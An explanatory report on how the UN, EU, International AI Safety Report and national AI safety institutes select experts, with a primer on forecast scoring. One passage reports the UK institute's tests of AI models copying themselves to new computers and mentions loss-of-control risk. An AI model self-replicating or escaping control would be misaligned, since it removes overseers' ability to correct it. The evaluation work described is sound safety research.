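# How expert advisory bodies on AI risk are selected, and whether selection predicts sound judgement

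## What do these bodies do, and what would sound judgement mean?

Expert advisory bodies on AI risk are groups of specialists who tell governments and international organisations what advanced AI systems can do, what harm might follow and how well existing protections work. Ministers, regulators and legislatures make the decisions. The bodies focus mainly on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most are new. Governments commissioned the first international scientific report on the subject at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The United Kingdom founded a testing institute the same year, and by the middle of 2026 the United Nations and the European Union each had a scientific panel.

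Whoever selects the members of an advisory body assumes, usually without saying so, that the people chosen will judge better than the candidates left out. That assumption can be tested, at least in part, and researchers have done so in other fields. Applying their results to AI panels is easier once it is clear what the panels do and what would count as doing it well.

### Four kinds of body

The International AI Safety Report is produced by a panel that synthesises published evidence, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The second edition is Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). A writing team of more than 30 people reviews the research literature, and experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comment on the drafts. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. It is meant to help governments with the "evidence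 dilemma", in which acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed.

The EU's Scientific Panel has the narrower job of advising a regulator. Its 60 independent experts help the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities apply the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The advertisement for members, the Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), covers evaluation methods, model classification and systemic risks (in the Act's sense, risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models). The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about such a risk, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an online guide to the Act.

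An AI safety institute uses its own staff to test models. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office, exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. By late 2025 its researchers had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They give models hacking problems, compare the models' laboratory advice with that of biologists, and pose as attackers to see how long a model's safeguards hold.

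In October 2026 President Donald Trump created a political task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put four serving officials in charge, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. They answer to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Its leaders hold executive power, so it is not strictly an advisory body, but it is relevant here because its members choose whose advice to take. At the first meeting they agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers.

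In practice the kinds overlap. Staff of the AI Security Institute, for instance, help to run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.

### Forecasts inside assessments

Here, a forecast means any claim about what will happen, or would happen under certain conditions, with or without a number. All four kinds of body depend on forecasts in this sense, including those whose members would rather call their work assessment.

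The institute's Trends Report says it "should not be read as a forecast", which is fair for its test results, but it also makes predictions. One concerns self-replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself to new computers. The testers used 11 simplified tasks, such as buying computing power or getting through an identity check. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The report then judges that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". No test produced that judgement. It is a prediction based on the authors' sense of how much harder self-replication would be in the real world than in the simplified tasks. The report also predicts that safeguards will not prevent all misuse.

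Bengio and colleagues also move from evidence to predictions. They write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that risk management measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents". In one place they report numerical probabilities, from a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, people with a top record of accuracy in a large forecasting tournament.

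A regulator's panel makes its forecast in an alert, which is most useful before any harm has happened. A task force may never write its forecast down. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) quotes the political scientist Philip Tetlock's point that every consequential act is an implicit forecast, because whoever acts assumes something about what will follow. For example, an official who decides against new rules assumes that the existing ones will be adequate.

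Most of these statements are hard to judge right or wrong. Dardaman and Gupta describe a forecast as having three steps: someone defines a question with clear criteria for settling it, people submit numerical estimates, and someone compares the estimates with the outcome. "Will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" doesn't meet the requirements of the first step because it has no date or threshold. One reader may also take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%.

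Accuracy in forecasting is only part of sound judgement. A panel that synthesises research has to decide which studies are sound, and an institute has to decide what is worth testing. Someone could be good at both and poor at predicting events. But researchers can score forecasting accuracy, and it is relevant to advice because governments ask for syntheses and tests mainly to help them make decisions before they know what will happen.

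### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If an adviser is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. An adviser can be good at one and poor at the other, as an invented example shows. Two advisers give probabilities for five events in the coming year.

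| Event | Outcome | Cautious adviser | Bold adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers break a new model's safeguards within a week | Happened | 60% | 90% |
| A developer postpones a release over safety | Happened | 60% | 90% |
| A freely downloadable model reaches a set test score | Happened | 60% | 90% |
| A second country adopts the UK's tests | Did not happen | 60% | 90% |
| A developer withdraws a model already on sale | Did not happen | 60% | 10% |

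Three of the five events happened, which matches the cautious adviser's forecasts of 60%, so that adviser is perfectly calibrated. But the cautious adviser has no discrimination, so the forecasts would not have helped a minister decide which of the five events to prepare for. The bold adviser is overconfident, because only three of the four events given a 90% chance happened, or 75%. The bold adviser's forecasts are still useful, because they averaged 90% for the events that happened and 50% for those that did not.

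The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. For each event, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), square it, and average the squares. Lower is better, and an adviser who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The cautious adviser's squared gaps are 0.16 three times and 0.36 twice, which average 0.24. The bold adviser's are 0.01 four times and 0.81 once, which average 0.17. The bold adviser wins, despite the expensive mistake on the fourth event. (Some researchers add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every score.)

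It is possible to split the score into its parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both advisers. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of events given that probability that happened, with more weight on probabilities used more often. Discrimination is the same kind of average, but of the squared gap between each of those shares and the overall 60%. Calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for the cautious adviser and 0.02 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.17 for the bold one, who loses a little on calibration but gains more on discrimination.

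Five events are far too few to choose an adviser by. If the developer in the second row had not postponed its release, the bold adviser would have scored 0.33 and the cautious one 0.28, so a single different outcome would have reversed their ranking. Researchers therefore prefer forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for the same events. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) draws on one four-year geopolitical tournament with 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions.

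They also point out that the ordinary Brier score doesn't account for when a forecast was made. A contestant can wait until the answer is fairly clear from the news, then make a confident forecast and outscore a rival who committed months earlier. Some researchers fill in the group's average forecast for the days a latecomer missed, but waiting still helps because the group also improves over time. Schuler and colleagues propose a version that gives later errors more weight, because they consider a mistake less excusable when the evidence is already available. Of the 22 earlier publications they list, 19 used the ordinary score, so most published rankings of forecasters have this flaw to some degree. The flaw is particularly important when judging advisers, because governments want early warnings.

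### Correlation and selection validity

Much of the evidence on choosing people is reported as correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measurements go together. At 1, the two rise together along an exact straight line. At 0, a straight-line rule doesn't help predict one from the other. Below 0, high values on one tend to go with low values on the other.

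Selection validity is the correlation between what a selection method measures, such as an interview rating or a publication count, and how well candidates later perform. Suppose a selector picks two candidates at random and appoints the one with the higher rating. With a validity of 0, the selector appoints the better performer half the time. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, this rises to about 60% of the time with a validity of 0.3, and about two-thirds with a validity of 0.5. Even a small edge can be worth having when there are many candidates for each place.

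For selection, the two measurements only need to stay correlated in the next group of candidates, whatever the reason for the correlation. Because lower Brier scores are better, a useful test of forecasting talent will correlate negatively with them unless the researchers have reversed the scale.

### What else appointments are for

Nobody appoints a panel for accuracy alone, and governments have good reasons to look for other qualities. Dardaman and Gupta suggest that recognised experts tend to have reputation, experience and communication skills, which do not guarantee the most accurate judgement on a given issue. They offer this as an observation, without data.

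An advisory body also needs to cover a range of fields, because an excellent forecaster who has never seen a biology laboratory may not know which questions to ask about one. The EU's implementing rules, published on EUR-Lex, require multidisciplinary experts with up-to-date knowledge of different aspects of AI.

Some qualities of an advisory body affect whether anyone will listen to it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, distinguishes two sources of authority, scientific credibility and political legitimacy. Scientific credibility comes from rigorous methods, independence from political influence and the freedom to present evidence that governments dislike. Governments grant political legitimacy to bodies they see as representative of different countries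 and responsive to their priorities. Oweke thinks too much government involvement damages the science and too little makes it irrelevant. In the negotiations over the UN's AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries resisted any channel for government influence.

Neither credibility nor legitimacy guarantees accuracy. A panel with a member from every region, no conflicts of interest (financial, professional or political ties that could affect a member's advice, or reasonably appear to) and faultless methods could still be wrong about what happens next. Conversely, most governments might ignore a panel that forecast very well if its members all came from one discipline and two countries.

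The goals do overlap. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Someone who knows Ethiopia may therefore see failures that a panel of Californians would miss, and a member whom a government appoints to improve representation may also add knowledge. Independence can also improve both trust and accuracy if ties to a company shift a member's judgement. How often these effects occur is an empirical question, and an appointment rule that makes a panel fairer does not necessarily improve its forecasts.

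### Risks that resolve too late

The hardest problem with judging these bodies by their accuracy is that the risks that worry governments most may not resolve for decades, if ever. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They call its likelihood, nature and timing unusually ambiguous. Some experts think it could end in human extinction, and others consider such outcomes implausible. Members of the EU's panel serve two-year terms, so a forecast that one of them made in 2026 about 2045 would come due after about nine terms, too late to help anyone decide whether to reappoint that member.

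Waiting would not solve the problem either, because a single outcome is weak evidence about who judged well. The superforecasters gave a sharp acceleration in AI progress an 8% chance, and the AI specialists gave it 20%. If it does not happen, the result favours the superforecasters by only 1.15 to 1 (92% divided by 80%). The evidence is even weaker for rarer events. If one adviser puts a catastrophe at 1% and another at 5%, and it does not happen, the result favours the first by 1.04 to 1. Advice can also change the outcome. When a warning leads developers to fix a fault and so prevents the harm, the adviser who gave it may look alarmist.

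The remaining option is to score people on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and to assume that those who do well will also judge distant questions better. This assumption has some support. In the tournament research that Schuler and colleagues review, the top 2% of forecasters stayed ahead of the others for three years running, over a wide variety of geopolitical questions, which is hard to attribute to luck. But they also argue that forecasting generally gets easier as an event approaches, because more and better information becomes available. Twenty years before an event, there may be so little information that even an excellent forecaster has almost nothing to base a forecast on. Data from a four-year tournament cannot establish whether the best forecasters would still outperform others at that range.

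## How do the UN, the EU and the International AI Safety Report choose their experts?

A selector who accepted that assumption would ask candidates for their past forecasts and score them, but none of the three international bodies lists forecasting record among its published criteria. The UN and the EU invite applications, look for expertise, and then balance nationality and gender. For the International AI Safety Report, the UK government picked a chair, and the chair picks the writers.

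### The UN panel

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened a temporary advisory group on AI, whose proposals included a standing scientific panel. The General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The panel's rules are in resolution 79/325, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer.

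The Secretary-General publishes an open call with criteria and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints. Each person needs "outstanding expertise" in AI or a neighbouring field and an ability to think across disciplines. The Secretary-General also has to balance regions and genders, take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, and give "due consideration" to people whom governments nominate. That last phrase seems like a compromise in the dispute Oweke described over governments' say in nominations. It leaves the Secretary-General free to decide how much a nomination counts.

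Other rules are stricter. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. But a disclosed interest does not automatically exclude a candidate, and the UN's *Panel Members* lists staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

In its *Open Call for Candidates*, the UN asked for expertise in AI itself, in its applications, or in related fields such as risk assessment, ethics and governance. To apply for the unpaid position, candidates had to fill in a form and email a CV of at most three pages, in English, between 25 September and 31 October 2025. The nearest the call comes to forecasting is "foresight and scenario-building", the last of its examples of governance expertise. People who build scenarios describe several ways the future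 might go, usually without giving probabilities, so even someone with decades of experience may have no predictions that anyone could score.

The UN's call was open to everyone, but some candidates needed their own government's approval first. In a notice that the University of Jijel circulated, Algerian officials asked for at least seven applications from each regional conference of universities and ten from the national research directorate. The higher education ministry would then validate the candidates before they applied online. No Algerian is on the final list. It is unclear how many other governments screened candidates this way.

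More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. In *Statement by the Secretary-General*, Guterres described an "independent review" of the candidates by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The reviewers may have been independent of governments, but all three belong to the UN system, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies also coordinates the panel's secretariat.

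The UN has published little about how candidates were scored. By its own account, the reviewers first assessed every candidate's expertise. The 40 were then chosen on a combined judgement of expertise, interdisciplinary perspective, balance and governments' nominations. UN Geneva's *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) reports that Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, told journalists that the people on the list had globally recognised expertise in AI, which suggests that reputation counted. But the resolution, the open call and the FAQ contain no points scale, weights or pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell whether the 40 were close to the top on expertise, or whether the reviewers judged several hundred people expert enough and then chose among them by nationality and gender.

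Nationality clearly counted for a lot. Twenty countries with two members each could have filled the panel. But the list published in February 2026 by IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, covers 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The other 34 countries got one place each, however many strong candidates they had. The second-best applicant from India could have lost out to someone from a smaller country whom the reviewers rated lower. The panel is also close to evenly split by gender, with 19 women and 21 men.

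The UN announced the list on 4 February 2026, and eight days later the General Assembly voted on the whole list at once. It approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The other 72 member states did not vote.

The United States objected to the panel. Lauren Lovelace, of the US mission to the UN, said the UN had gone far beyond its proper role and abilities in creating it, and expressed concern about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen its members (AP, 2026). The charge of overreach would apply to any UN panel on AI, however good its members. The complaint about transparency has some merit, because outsiders can't check how the reviewers narrowed 2,600 people down to 40.

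Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned Russian bank, and Ukraine's delegate saw a potential conflict of interest. The Assembly was voting on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote against Neznamov alone, and it abstained.

The British delegate was more concerned with what the members would do next, and urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. On 3 March the members elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The resolution limited this choice too, requiring one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

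### The EU's Scientific Panel

Article 68 of the EU AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of selecting members of the EU body, without a vote by any assembly. Members need scientific or technical expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or models, and an ability to work "diligently, accurately and objectively". The selection rules of the three bodies don't mention accuracy anywhere else.

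The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), open from 16 June to 14 September 2025, lists the criteria for the first intake. Candidates needed a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, as well as professional experience and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, from cyber offence to measuring the computing power that developers use in training. One area, the evaluation of general-purpose models, includes benchmarks, adversarial testing and "forecasting of AI capabilities and risks".

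The call lists forecasting as a field of expertise. A candidate could qualify by publishing papers on forecasting methods, whether or not their own forecasts had come true. A superforecaster with years of top scores but no research would have found it harder to qualify, because they would have had to persuade the Commission that their scores counted as scientific impact.

The application documents also gave the Commission little evidence of applicants' accuracy. Each applicant sent a statement of motivation (up to two pages), a CV (preferably no more than four pages) and a declaration of interests, and could add a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise. The call included no forecasting test and did not require past predictions, though applicants could describe a forecasting record in the motivation statement and the Commission could request further documents, such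 as publications.

The EU is much stricter than the UN about company ties. Applicants and panel members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, so the Google DeepMind and Meta employees on the UN panel would be ineligible. The ban does not cover past jobs, so someone who left an AI company a month before applying could still qualify. Candidates must declare relevant jobs from the previous five years, along with consultancies, advisory posts and research funding.

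Nationality also limits who can be chosen. Each EU member state gets between one and three members, as does each of the other three countries in the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The minimum of one applies only if a qualified candidate comes forward and the panel can still cover the fields it needs. Even with these conditions, the minimum can commit 30 of the 60 places before anyone compares candidates across countries. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48 of the 60, must be nationals of these 30 countries.

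The Commission also aims for gender balance and prefers the underrepresented gender when two candidates are equally qualified. This preference will decide more places if the Commission sorts candidates into a few broad bands than if it marks them out of 100, because broad bands produce more ties.

The European Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026. More than 1,000 people had applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), where one of the members works. The Commission's list includes 49 members from the EU or the wider European Economic Area, one more than the minimum. Every EU member state has at least one member, seven have three, and Liechtenstein has none. The 11 from elsewhere include two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only 12 places were open to people from outside the area, so the Commission might well have appointed more of them without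 that limit. Most members work in universities. The Commission has published their biographies and declarations of interest, but its account of the selection does not include any scores.

Some of the most important choices come after appointment, when the Commission can appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for each task that the AI Office requests. It consults the panel's chair on these appointments and pays the three for their work. Three people may therefore draft an opinion that carries the authority of the 60-member panel. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, and under the regulation the Commission appoints the chair. Members can also start work on their own initiative, including on a qualified alert, which needs a majority of the panel.

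The Commission can dismiss members who lose their independence, breach confidentiality or stop contributing effectively. It can also renew a member's two-year term, but the regulation gives no criteria for renewal, so the Commission does not have to consider whether the member's past advice proved right.

### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley summit, the UK government announced that it had commissioned Bengio to chair the report. The government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) describes Bengio as a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. It mentions no open call or other candidates.

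The choice of chair matters more for the International AI Safety Report than for the UN or EU panels, because the chair has the final say over the text. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which contains the procedures for the first edition, gives the chair final authority over the report's scope, its wording and the membership of the writing group. The chair also appoints a group of senior advisers. Writers should come from "a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise", and the chair should choose them in line with the report's general principles, such as objectivity and the inclusion of experts with a breadth of views. The procedures call for transparency about contributors' interests, but they do not require a PhD, limit the number of writers from one country or ban people who work for AI companies.

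Governments nominate a separate Expert Advisory Panel, whose members comment on drafts. If members disagree with something, the chair and the secretariat try to reach a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides, so a government's nominee cannot insist on a change. The panel then sees a near-final version, and members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

This limit on governments' influence seems important given whom they nominate. The UK government's July 2025 list of the advisory panel, *International AI Safety Report*, has 31 names, more than half of them officials of governments or international organisations. The US nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. Only four members, from Brazil, Chile, China and India, were listed with academic posts. Officials can tell the writers what governments need to know and whether a draft is clear,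 but many of them would not meet the EU's requirement of proven scientific impact. Bengio and colleagues do not list the United States among the nominating countries in the 2026 edition.

The writing team for that edition has two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Under the chair's leadership, they had "full discretion over its content". Another 24 people served as senior advisers, and the chair included people with differing opinions. Geoffrey Hinton has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, while Arvind Narayanan has argued that estimates of such risks are too unreliable to guide policy. AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, were among the organisations that reviewed the draft.

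Under the 2024 procedures, the secretariat also advises the chair on whom to recruit. In 2026 nine of its staff came from the UK's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Montréal research institute that Bengio founded. The writers control the text, but the UK government chose the chair, who selects the writers, and it employs most of the secretariat's staff.

Having so much control lets the chair recruit a biologist or an economist as soon as a chapter needs one, without an open call or a vote, and settle an argument without weakening a sentence until 30 governments accept it. However, any blind spot in the chair's judgement can affect both the choice of writers and the final wording. The senior advisers and outside reviewers may notice it, but the chair decides what to do about it.

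The three bodies also share some of their experts. Bengio is on all of them. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, both senior advisers to the report, are on the UN panel. Fredrik Heintz, another senior adviser, is on the EU panel with two of the report's writers, Maksym Andriushchenko and Charlotte Stix. Six more members of the EU panel, including its chair, informally reviewed the report. In total, ten of the EU panel's 60 members had some part in the report. Agreement among the three bodies about a risk is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be, because the same people may have shaped more than one body's conclusion.

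### How the IPCC picks authors

The UK government modelled the report's principles partly on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. Experts cannot apply to the IPCC directly. For the seventh assessment, nominations come from governments, accredited observer organisations and members of the IPCC's Bureau, the scientists who lead its work (IPCC, 2025). The Bureau then selects the experts. It considers expertise and range of views, geographical representation, gender balance, and the mix of people with and without IPCC experience, according to the UK government's *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025).

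The IPCC told member states that the Bureau members responsible for the three main volumes of its seventh assessment chose 664 people from more than 3,771 nominees. Those chosen came from 111 countries and nearly half were women, according to the Climate Centre's *Red Cross Red Crescent joins author line-up for IPCC’s 7th global assessment* (2025).

Governments propose many of the IPCC's candidate authors, whereas the governments behind the International AI Safety Report propose only people who comment on it. Scientists make the final choice of authors in both cases. At the UN, governments can nominate candidates and also vote on the final list.

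The IPCC also handles dissent differently from the International AI Safety Report. The IPCC (2024) rules require lead authors to record views that are scientifically valid but "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view". Under the AI Safety Report's procedures, authors should acknowledge disagreement among experts, but an adviser who disagrees with the chair has to ask for a footnote.

None of the AI bodies has a rule about considering newcomers, as the IPCC does. Such a rule might reduce the overlap in their membership, although there are probably far fewer specialists in frontier AI than climate scientists. The IPCC's selection criteria do not include a record of accurate judgement either.

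### What the criteria measure

The UN chose about 1.5% of candidates for its panel and the EU chose fewer than 6%, compared with about 18% for the IPCC. In its FAQ, the UN credits its 2,600 applications with "ensuring world-class expertise", though a large field of applicants may not guarantee quality.

But a low selection ratio improves judgement only if the selectors measure something related to judgement. If ratings and later performance both follow a bell curve, and the selectors simply take the candidates with the highest ratings, the benefit is:

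Average advantage in performance = selection validity × average advantage in ratings

Both advantages are relative to the average applicant, in standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread, and on a bell curve about two-thirds of people are within one of the average.) The top 40 of 2,600 applicants would have ratings about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the ratings had a validity of 0.3 for judgement, those 40 would be about 0.75 standard deviations above average in it, and a typical member would judge better than about 77% of the applicants. With a validity of 0.1, that would fall to about 60%. With a validity of 0, the 40 would judge no better than applicants picked at random.

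The top 60 of the EU's 1,000 applicants would have an average rating about 2 standard deviations above the mean. With a validity of 0.4, their advantage in judgement would be 0.8 standard deviations, slightly more than the UN would get from 2,600 applicants with a validity of 0.3. Modestly better selection measures can therefore improve a panel's judgement more than another 1,600 applications would. All of these figures are upper limits, because the rules on nationality and gender prevent the selectors from simply taking the highest-rated applicants.

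Nobody has published evidence of how well these bodies' selection criteria predict sound judgement. Most of the criteria concern a candidate's qualifications, reputation, nationality or employer, which are easy to check from a CV, and several have good reasons unrelated to accuracy. Requiring scored forecasts would also have ruled out many strong researchers, because few have ever entered a forecasting tournament. Still, the lack of such a requirement looks odd, because the work of the UN and EU panels depends on judging what will happen next. The UN calls its panel an "early-warning system", and the EU's panel can alert a regulator to a risk before any harm occurs.

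The International AI Safety Report has dealt with this partly by using outside forecasts. The 2026 edition drew on work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, and by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Members of a body that does this need to be able to tell good forecasts from bad ones, but do not have to be good forecasters themselves.

| Criterion | UN panel | EU panel | International AI Safety Report (writers) |
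|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Open application; governments can also nominate | Open application | Recruitment by the chair |
| Final choice | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission | Chair |
| Expertise | Outstanding expertise in AI or a related field | PhD or equivalent experience, and proven scientific impact | Range of backgrounds and expertise |
| Ties to AI companies | Disclosure | No job or contract with an AI provider; disclosure | Transparency about interests |
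| Nationality | At most two members per nationality | One to three per EU or EEA country; at least four-fifths from these countries | No rule |
| Gender | Balance | Preference for the underrepresented gender between equally qualified candidates | No rule |
| Forecasting as a field of expertise | "Foresight and scenario-building" | "Forecasting of AI capabilities and risks" | No mention |
| Record of accurate judgement | Not a criterion | Not a criterion, though members must be able to work "accurately" | Not a criterion |
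| Forecasting test | None in the open call | None in the call | None in the procedures |

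## How do national governments staff AI safety institutes and task forces?

Most members of the UN and EU panels keep their main jobs and give advice part-time. An AI safety institute needs full-time staff, so governments staff it more like a research laboratory. Ministers or senior officials pick the leaders, sometimes without a competition, while technical staff apply for advertised jobs. Many of the technical staff come from AI companies, because few people elsewhere have worked on the most capable models.

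As an employer, an institute can learn more about candidates than the European Commission could from written applications. It can ask them to do a sample of the work, interview them several times, and watch them for months before making the job permanent. It also doesn't need to spread its places across dozens of countries. But testing programming skill may reveal little about a candidate's judgement of risk. The institute's leaders, who decide what to study and what to tell ministers, may never take the tests their staff take.

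### The UK's AI Security Institute

In June 2023 UK ministers directly appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the Foundation Model Taskforce. They knew his opinion of the risks, because two months earlier he had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

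Hogarth also owned shares in AI companies. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), his investments in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI fell directly within the taskforce's scope. He sold the first three at the prices of June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened to the companies afterwards. He arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share what the institute learned with outside business contacts.

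Hogarth remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but agreed to take no part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. The EU bars employees of AI providers from its panel, whereas the UK government appointed an investor and then tried to manage the conflicts of interest. This let the government recruit someone who knew the industry well, but it had to rely on Hogarth to step aside when necessary.

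In September 2023 the UK government named an advisory board for the taskforce. It included Bengio, Paul Christiano (a former OpenAI researcher) and the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The AI Security Institute describes its board members as leaders in national security and machine learning, but this description does not include a rule for choosing them.

The institute has had three directors. Oliver Ilott, the first, moved to a more senior government post in 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director that autumn. The institute confirmed his appointment only after a journalist asked, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 Henry de Zoete became director and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. De Zoete had advised the government on AI, helped to set up the institute and founded a company that managed household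 bills, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. Nate Burnikell, who had spent a decade in government departments, became chief strategy officer at the same time.

Neither Transformer nor UKTN mentions a competition or any criteria for the director's job. Officials had already seen de Zoete at work through de Zoete's history with the institute, and may have based their choice on that. Such first-hand knowledge could well be better evidence than a CV, but outsiders can't check it, and relying on it favours people the government already knows.

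The rules for ordinary staff are clearer. UK law requires civil service managers to appoint on merit, after a fair and open competition, though there are exceptions, including one for temporary posts. The institute's advertisements for research jobs in 2024 and 2025 told candidates to expect some or all of the following stages:

1. an initial interview
2. a technical test to do at home
3. a second interview, which included a review of the test
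4. a third interview
5. a final interview with senior leaders.

The take-home test is a work sample, a small piece of the job itself. Writing code to measure what a model can do shows the institute skills that a publication list does not. In the review, interviewers can also ask why the candidate chose one method over another, which comes closer to testing judgement. But the advertisements do not mention forecasts, and the institute does not appear to have published its marking scheme or compared test results with recruits' later performance.

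The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, with experience in companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. These people know how companies build and test their models, and they now test models made by their former employers and sometimes by former colleagues.

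### Canada, Japan, Singapore and India

Other governments have put their institutes in different places, which changes who does the hiring. Canada's institute, founded in 2024, is part of the federal industry department, which must by law appoint staff on merit and free from political influence. "Merit" here means meeting the essential qualifications for the post, including any language requirement. The law lets a manager consider only one person, so the appointee need not be the best of several candidates. CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, runs a research programme for the institute and awards grants through open calls.

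Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024, so a university employs the researchers. Japan placed its institute inside a government agency for information technology that year. Its first head, Akiko Murakami, came from an insurance company, Sompo Japan. India announced its institute in 2025 and planned it as a network of universities and research bodies, so the government selects institutions and each institution decides which of its people do the work.

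### The US centre

The US government has renamed its AI safety institute twice and changed its leader more than twice. President Joe Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the Commerce Department. The first director was Elizabeth Kelly, a White House aide who had been a "driving force" behind Biden's executive order on AI, according to VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, later announced more senior staff, including Christiano, from the UK taskforce's advisory board. She called them "the best in their fields", according to the US Department of Commerce.

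Most of the institute's employees were still on probation when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In the US civil service, probation applies to new recruits and to some people who have recently changed agency or become managers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains that probation is no sign of poor work but makes employees much easier to dismiss. On its first day, the new administration suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees. The institute escaped the cuts at first because it had support in Congress and the technology industry and because its staff had technical expertise, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). Probation lets employers correct hiring mistakes, but it also lets a new government dismiss almost all of a new organisation's staff at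 once.

In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the spring of 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center, but reversed the decision within days. It then chose Chris Fall, who resigned after three months.

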